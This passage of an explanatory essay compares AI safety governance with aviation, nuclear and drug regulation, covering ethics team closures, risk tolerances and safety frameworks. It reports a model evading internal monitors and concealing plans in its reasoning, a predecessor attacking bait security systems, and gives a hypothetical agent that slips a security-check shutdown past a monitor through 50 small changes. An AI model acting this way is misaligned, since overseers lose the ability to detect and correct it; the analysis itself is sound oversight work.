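- Companies rewarded results they could measure, such as revenue or time spent on the site. Engineers asked what fairness score they had to reach, and there was often no good answer.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

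The ethics staff could rarely give orders, so they relied on charm and persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another left his company because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing to protect him if he did.

These studies explain well how ethics work can fail in a company where almost everyone supports it, but they can't show how often it fails. The interviewers found people partly through referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people who saw the worst failures may have been among those who didn't take part.

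The best recent evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found progress. In the early studies, developers sometimes came across bias by chance or discussed it in casual conversation. From 2023, more of them described specialised jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and managers who counted good documentation towards staff performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and complaints about understaffing and short deadlines continued into 2025.

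Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it. The count of 120 papers measures how often researchers heard a complaint, not the share of companies where it is true. Nearly all the evidence comes from asking people about their work, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for this pattern, in which a company keeps its ethics staff and procedures but they lose influence on decisions as competition grows. It differs from "ethics washing", which means using ethics to look good to outsiders. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using public documents and news reports. The idea fits the interviews, but documents alone can't show that competition caused the loss of influence.

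### Teams without a legal mandate

An AI company can usually close an ethics team whenever it likes, while a hospital that closed its ethics committee without replacing it could have trouble with its accreditation.

Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later, before it had met. More than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council would only have given advice, so Google lost little formal oversight. Still, an institution whose staff dislike a member of its research ethics board can't solve the problem by doing without a board.

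Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022, moving most of the others elsewhere in the company, and an executive told staff that the work was shifting into the product teams. He also said senior management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in early 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work there and in its product teams over the previous six years.

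OpenAI has closed three teams that people often mention together, though they did different jobs. Superalignment was a safety team that did technical research on controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI created it in July 2023, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and dissolved it in May 2024, folding its work into broader research. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned after a long disagreement with management over priorities. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

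The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready, but he left mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI divided his staff among other teams. Some of their projects were to go to Mission Alignment, a new team meant to keep the company true to its founding purpose of benefiting humanity.

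OpenAI also dissolved its seven-member Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was wrapping up and took the title of chief futurist. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and moved the other members to different teams.

Two researchers publicly resigned in the same week. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that the money would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter describing constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Tech Brew also repeated a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January, after she opposed a planned adult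 mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI cited an allegation that she had discriminated on the basis of sex, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

Resignations show that some well-informed people were unhappy enough to leave. But their reasons varied, and people who were content to stay had less reason to make their views public.

### Spreading the work or diluting it

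The companies usually reply that they moved the work into other teams. This deserves to be taken seriously, because the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of early involvement in products. A specialist who sits with the designers can change a feature in an afternoon, whereas a central team might first hear of it a week before launch. Airlines also make safety part of every department's job, but an American airline must still have a director of safety, so someone still oversees safety across the whole airline.

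To tell whether a company has spread the work or diluted it, an outsider could trace one task the old team did. Microsoft's ethics and society team, for example, had warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles. The outsider could ask who gives that kind of warning now, how much of their week they have for it, and whether they can reach a senior executive if the product manager says no. The company has probably spread the task if it can name that person, but may well have dropped it if everyone says that all staff are responsible.

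Results matter more than organisation charts, so a company could publish how many launches its ethics reviewers changed or delayed in the years before and after a reorganisation. A fall would be a warning sign, but it could also mean that designers were catching problems earlier, which the company would need to show with examples. The company could also follow the hospitals' practice and have managers write down their reasons whenever they reject a reviewer's advice.

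Outsiders have almost none of this information about the teams described here, so they can't say with confidence which closures diluted the work. OpenAI's case looks worse than Microsoft's in one respect, because some of AGI Readiness's projects were due to move to a team that OpenAI closed sixteen months later. Anyone tracing those projects would have to follow them through two reorganisations.

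### A chatbot that people come to depend on

Suppose a recently divorced man talks to a chatbot for four hours a day and stops returning his friends' calls. The chatbot is warm and patient, remembers everything, is available at any hour, and works exactly as its designers intended. Is this a problem of safety or of ethics?

A team that tests for dangerous capabilities might well pass the chatbot, because most AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on extreme dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it would help with neither. But medicine treats dependence as a safety problem even when the product works. Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, calm people down, but in 2020 the FDA made their manufacturers strengthen the warnings about addiction and dependence.

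AI companies have begun to move the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It is less clear how much harm this attachment does. In a four-week study of about a thousand people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but lonely people may use it more.

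The line between safety and ethics depends partly on whether anyone has defined a harm and found a way to measure it. Even if safety staff found through good tests that a warmer personality comforts fifty users for every one it makes dependent, someone would still have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable and whether the company should profit from the dependent user's attention. Hitzig's worry about advertising applies here, because a company that sells advertisements usually earns more when people stay longer.

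For a sedative, the FDA makes a large part of that judgement, and a doctor makes the rest for each patient. For chatbots, lawmakers have only started to make it. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The company still mostly decides how attached to let an adult become. If it has closed its ethics team and its safety team considers only catastrophes, the decision will probably fall to a product manager whose targets include keeping people in the conversation.

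## Finding hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires working out what could go wrong and how often. Aircraft and reactor engineers have developed methods for this since the 1960s, and regulators have set numerical limits for some of the risks. Such a limit is a risk tolerance, the greatest amount of a given harm that an organisation or regulator states in advance it will accept. AI companies test their models' abilities at length, but they mostly describe the remaining risk in words such as "low".

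### Aircraft

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list an aircraft's components, ask how each could fail, and trace what would happen next. A hydraulic pump, for example, might leak, seize or deliver too little pressure. The engineers record each failure on its own line in a table, with its effect on the aircraft and how the crew would notice it.

Fault tree analysis starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. Suppose the disaster is losing all hydraulic pressure, and the aircraft has three pumps that each fail once in 10,000 flight hours. All three must fail, so engineers join the failures with an "and" gate and multiply their probabilities. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three pumps in the same hour is one in a trillion.

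Suppose contaminated fluid can also disable all three pumps at once, and does so once in 10 million hours. Either route leads to the disaster, so an "or" gate adds the two probabilities, and the total is about one in 10 million. A fourth pump would hardly reduce that total, so analysts spend much of their time looking for common causes. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the damage drained all three of the plane's separate hydraulic systems, leading to a crash that killed 112 people.

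The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309 explains how much risk is acceptable from "failure conditions", which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. A catastrophic condition, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit for the next most serious category is about one in 10 million. Under the regulation behind the circular, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

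The figure of one in a billion came from accident records and a rough assumption. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all system faults combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

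Consider a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in all. For one failure condition exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures is:

3,000,000 hours × 1/1,000,000,000 per hour = 0.003 a year

That is one failure in about 330 years. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would average about one failure every three years. Real fleets have far fewer, partly because engineers bring most conditions well below the limit.

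The limit protects passengers only if engineers classify the hazard correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the ban on designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, and MCAS could activate on the reading of a single sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

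### Reactors

Nuclear engineers use fault trees too, as part of a larger method called probabilistic risk assessment. They begin with an event that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and draw a branching diagram of what happens as each safety system works or fails. They use fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch.

For example, a nuclear plant might lose its outside electricity supply once in 30 years. Both backup generators might fail to start in one of every 500 such outages, and in one of every five of those failures, workers might not restore power before the batteries run out and the fuel overheats. Multiplying these invented figures gives one core-damage accident in 75,000 years from this sequence. Analysts repeat this calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results. They can then estimate how much radioactive material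 would escape and how many people it would harm.

In 1986 the NRC decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and it set a similar goal for cancer. These goals are hard to check directly, so the NRC's staff use simpler benchmarks. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For new designs, a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years. For existing plants, a large release that happens before people nearby can get away should occur less than once in 100,000 years.

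The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats its main risk figures as goals, so a plant does not automatically lose its licence by missing one. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four regulated industries, instead describes them as limits that operators must show they meet. It also reports that France's figure for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. Britain relies less on numbers. Its operators must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and they must defend that judgement in a safety case.

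### Medical devices and drugs

ISO 14971 sets out a cycle of steps for managing the risks of medical devices. For example, the maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, first describes how nurses should use the pump and how they might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each resulting harm, and compares these estimates with criteria it chose in advance.

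If a nurse could type 50 instead of 5.0 on a drug pump, the pump's maker has to consider remedies in a fixed order. It first looks for a safer design, such as a pump that cannot deliver a lethal dose. It then considers a protective measure, such as an alarm, and finally a warning in the manual. The maker also checks whether the remedy has created new hazards and weighs the total remaining risk against the medical benefit. It keeps collecting information after the pump goes on sale.

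The standard sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Device makers choose their own criteria, much as AI companies do, but for higher-risk devices an outside reviewer examines the result before the device can be sold.

Drug regulators weigh benefit against harm case by case. A risk of liver failure that would be acceptable in a cancer drug would rule out a headache pill. Whether a risk is acceptable can also depend on the conditions under which a drug is used. The makers of natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The estimated risk was about one in 1,000. The FDA allowed the drug back in 2006 for patients who accepted that risk and joined a monitoring programme.

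Clinical trials can miss rare harms, and so can AI tests. If none of 3,000 volunteers in a trial suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

| What could happen | Most that is acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | About 1 in a billion flight hours | FAA, in AC 25.1309 |
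| Serious damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | NRC, as a benchmark |
| Large radioactive release from a new reactor design | 1 in a million reactor-years | NRC, as a benchmark |
| Harm from a medical device | Criteria set for each device | The maker, under ISO 14971, with outside review |
| Side effects of a drug | No fixed number; depends on the benefit | The drug regulator |

### A billion conversations a day

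An AI company could try to borrow the aviation limit and aim for no more than one serious failure in a billion conversations. For a service that handles a billion conversations a day, the sum is:

1,000,000,000 conversations × 1/1,000,000,000 per conversation = 1 failure a day

That makes 365 failures a year. To match the imaginary airline fleet's 0.003 failures a year for one failure condition, the service could fail in only about one in 120 trillion conversations. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to specify what it counts and how much of that activity there will be. They also have to specify how bad the failure is, because a plane crash can kill hundreds of people, whereas most people who receive a dangerous answer from a chatbot will do nothing with it.

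Nobody could confirm such rates by testing alone. By the same statistics as in the drug trial, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion conversations without a failure. The aviation equivalent is three billion flight hours, which the fleet of 1,000 airliners would need 1,000 years to fly. Aircraft engineers instead test parts and calculate how their failures combine. AI developers can't do this with a model because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

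Averages are also misleading when people cause failures on purpose. If one user finds wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can use it within hours, whereas a worn pump on one aircraft doesn't wear out the pumps on others.

### How AI safety frameworks work

An AI company's safety framework usually begins with threat models, which are accounts of how a model might contribute to a disaster. In one common threat model, a person with a science degree who wants to harm people asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus. The company then tests whether its model has the abilities needed to help, for instance by asking it to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. The framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards or halt.

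Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model could replace the world-class specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design such a weapon.
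- **Sabotage by the model itself.** People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, so that it could plausibly do something that made a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

"Doubled" here means that two years of normal progress happen in one. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

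For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The company also vets users who need an exemption, pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and protects the model against theft.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the "high" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is unusually specific about severity but doesn't include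 a probability.

Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers. OpenAI's framework tracks cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table has no separate row for them. An aircraft engineer can check a parts list to see if anything has been missed, but a general-purpose model has no such list, and people use it for purposes its makers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse were immature and that most organisations did not list misuse scenarios systematically.

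The tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. Unlike hydraulic pumps, models may also be increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

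### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if these weren't ready.

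Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards to the industry list. One of these calls for a strong argument that even a hostile state's best hackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone. In place of the old promises, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Version 3.0 also introduced the company's risk reports, which must estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Drug regulators weigh risks and benefits in a similar way, but here the company judges its own product.

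Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case when it asked others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

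These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The current policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Every company can make the same argument, however, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Keeping the old wording was also risky because, as Anthropic pointed out, the company could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and then claimed to have kept its promise.

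If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model past the automated-research threshold, it still promises to delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document published a day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerned a single model and the one to investors concerned the direction of the company's research.

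Crossing this threshold does not automatically stop Anthropic's work. The company must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version leaves out important information. It also plans to improve security, monitor its own AI development more closely and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them without anyone deciding how much risk is acceptable.

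### Why a capability threshold is not a risk tolerance

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk tolerance is the most harm people will accept. Two companies could have identical models that can help make a weapon. If one gives access only to 200 vetted scientists and the other lets anyone download the model, both have reached the same threshold, but the second has created a much larger risk.

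As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of attacks is then 0.001 a year. An unguarded model that made each group ten times more likely to succeed would raise this to 0.01. If safeguards stopped 90 of the 100 groups from getting any help, the expected number would fall to 0.0019, still nearly twice what it was without AI.

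Capability tests help to estimate only one number in this calculation, the tenfold increase. The company also needs to know how many groups are trying, how well the safeguards work and how many people an attack would kill. Even with all these numbers, someone would have to decide whether 0.0019 is acceptable.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes scores on such tests as inputs to a risk estimate and says they can't replace it. It is easy to mistake the scores for the estimate because crossing a threshold leads to action, which makes it seem that someone has dealt with the risk.

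Anthropic's risk reports go further than capability scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the danger of sabotage into a chain of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known faults in their behaviour would do little expected harm. This is a real attempt to reason from hazard to harm. But the claims use terms such as "somewhat unlikely" and "low", which readers may interpret quite differently.

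A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic raised its risk rating for sabotage from "very low" to "low" between February and August. The rating for known weapons also worsened, after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Outside reviewers have found the words hard to test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was "very low" and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A model can therefore pose little risk after crossing a threshold or,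 in principle, a lot of risk without crossing one.

### Tracing the path to harm

Risk modelling tries to estimate how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues divide the work into writing out each step from the hazard to the final harm, and then estimating the likelihood and damage at each step. For a cyberattack, the steps might be choosing a target, getting in, avoiding detection and demanding a ransom. Analysts can then ask which steps a new model makes easier.

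SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, built nine such models of cyberattacks in 2025. Its researchers asked experts to translate scores on hacking tests into changes in the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. They then ran thousands of simulated cases to see how uncertain the totals were. The results are estimates based largely on opinion, but a critic can find the step she disagrees with and change it, which she can't do when a risk is simply rated "low".

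Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for accidents that could happen even when every part works as designed. They first name the losses they want to prevent. Then they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For each instruction a controller can give, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, not give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

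Suppose an AI agent writes software for a company, a monitoring program checks each change, and an engineer approves the work. The agent splits a large job into 50 small changes. The monitor finds nothing wrong with any single change, so the engineer approves them all. Together, the changes switch off a security check. A list of component failures would miss this, because no component failed. STPA would lead analysts to ask what the engineer needs to see before approving a change.

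In 2025 the safety researcher Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published argument that a company could safely control an AI agent, and found possible causes of failure that less structured methods might miss. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one exercise on paper. STPA also does not estimate probabilities, and its results depend on how well the analysts draw the diagram.

### False precision

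No one has used AI to cause a pandemic, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it will happen. Expert estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. A company that published a figure of one in 50,000 might give managers and the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Staff under pressure could also adjust their assumptions until the estimate fell just below the limit.

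Experience with nuclear power supports this worry. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, the Rasmussen report of 1975, gave very low odds of a serious accident. A review for the NRC in 1978 found that the report had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the NRC withdrew its support for the report's summary. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, with at least five core meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark, although the total includes old designs that American regulators would never have approved.

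Engineers are especially cautious about estimating how likely software is to fail. Aviation regulators require a stricter development process when an error would do more harm, rather than asking for the probability that a program contains a design error. Under the main standard for medical software, makers assessing a program's risks must assume that it will fail. Nobody wrote an AI model's behaviour line by line, so there is even less reason to trust a calculated failure rate for one.

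The Rasmussen report found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. In March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the report's summary, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The report's estimates of total risk were unreliable, but its comparison of causes was sound, and the NRC later returned to its method.

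Describing a risk in words can hide as much disagreement as giving it a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Writers and readers of an AI risk report could disagree just as widely about what "low" means without noticing. A range, such as between one in 1,000 and one in a million a year, would show the uncertainty, and others could still challenge it.

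The objection is therefore a weak reason to avoid estimates, though it is a good reason to distrust a single precise figure. Some parts of the problem are also easy to measure, such as how often a company's classifiers miss a test attack, or how long a gap in them lasts before anyone notices. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe doesn't require a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine firm requirements of this kind with calculated risks. They doubt that anyone can yet give firm guarantees about a model's behaviour, but a company could apply such a rule to the people and computers around the model, for instance by making sure that no single employee can copy it.

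Better science won't settle how much risk to tolerate, which is a separate problem from measuring it. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly make this choice in the older industries, often after a disaster. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. An AI company that sets its own limit has a conflict of interest because it keeps the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation that would begin with compulsory risk assessments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such a law would make companies estimate the risk, but lawmakers or a regulator would still have to decide how much of it the public should accept.

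## Deciding to go ahead

An aircraft maker, a reactor operator or a drug company must convince a regulator that the risks are acceptable before going ahead, which usually takes years. At a frontier AI company, the decision is mostly up to its own leaders, who can make it within weeks.

### Aircraft, reactors and drugs

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The FAA and the maker first agree which rules apply and how the maker will show that it meets each one. If the design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787.

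The maker then has to produce the evidence. It bends a wing until it carries one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and shows that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits. Test pilots fly prototypes, and FAA pilots join in once the agency accepts the early results. Boeing flew 787s for about 20 months before the FAA certified the design in August 2011. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years. Certification still doesn't catch every fault. Batteries overheated on two 787s in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the American fleet for three months.

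A reactor operator has to convince the NRC's staff that the plant is safe, mainly with calculations of how it would respond to accidents such as a burst pipe. A committee of outside experts gives the NRC a second opinion, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build and run two new reactors in March 2008 and got their licences in February 2012. The NRC let them load fuel into the first reactor only in August 2022, after they had completed the inspections and tests listed in the licence. The reactor began supplying power commercially in July 2023, 15 years after the application, although construction took most of that time. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

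Drug makers ask for permission at the beginning and again at the end. After tests on animals, the company sends the FDA its plan for human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The trials then grow in three phases:

1. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mainly to find a safe dose.
2. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for as long as two years, to see whether it seems to work.
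3. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years.

The company then applies to sell the drug. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to finish an ordinary review about ten months later. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so drug companies plan for most of their candidates to fail, whereas AI companies plan on the next model launching.

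### From training to release

Developers train a model in stages. In a late stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Staff save copies of the model during training and start testing them before it ends. They also start using the model for their own work long before customers can.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much of this process for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September. Testers wanted to know whether Astra had reached "critical", the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's safety framework, for cyberattacks. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs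 in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate exercise led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level.

OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI adds separate filters. Testers also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation, with security systems left nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

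Such results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and then to the chief executive for a decision. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient. Two days later it began a phased release, initially limited to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. The card reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that the lack of failures in its tests did not prove that the model would be reliable in other settings.

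The candour is welcome, but a company writes a system card to explain a decision it has already made, whereas a drugmaker has to persuade a regulator that can refuse its application. California requires large developers to publish a similar report by the time they release a model, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice send one to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither arrangement requires official approval before release.

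### How long the testing takes

OpenAI spent about six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, the company was giving some testers only days to evaluate a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. METR had four weeks to test GPT-5 before its release in August 2025.

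David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned about a month after Astra's release. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

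The number of days spent testing is a crude measure of how thorough the testing was, because computers can now run many tests very quickly. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. No test pilot could make that many flights before a launch. But some harms take time to appear, however many computers a company has. To find out whether a chatbot gradually makes lonely people dependent on it, researchers have to follow real people for months.

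Outsiders test some AI models before release, but only when the company lets them, whereas an aircraft maker cannot choose which of its models the FAA's test pilots fly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety lab, both examined Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI included their evaluations in the system card. Three weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. This was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. OpenAI did let the institute test its next major model, and the system card includes the results, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

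The United States has a voluntary scheme too. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can let federal agencies examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. An early draft allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies lobbied for less, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The order covers hacking ability, which the government measures with classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The government finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company that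 ignores the scheme can still release its model. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance.

### Danger before release

During the test built from known flaws in V8, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. The test environment contained the attack, and OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. But Astra was dangerous enough to need containing before any customer had used it.

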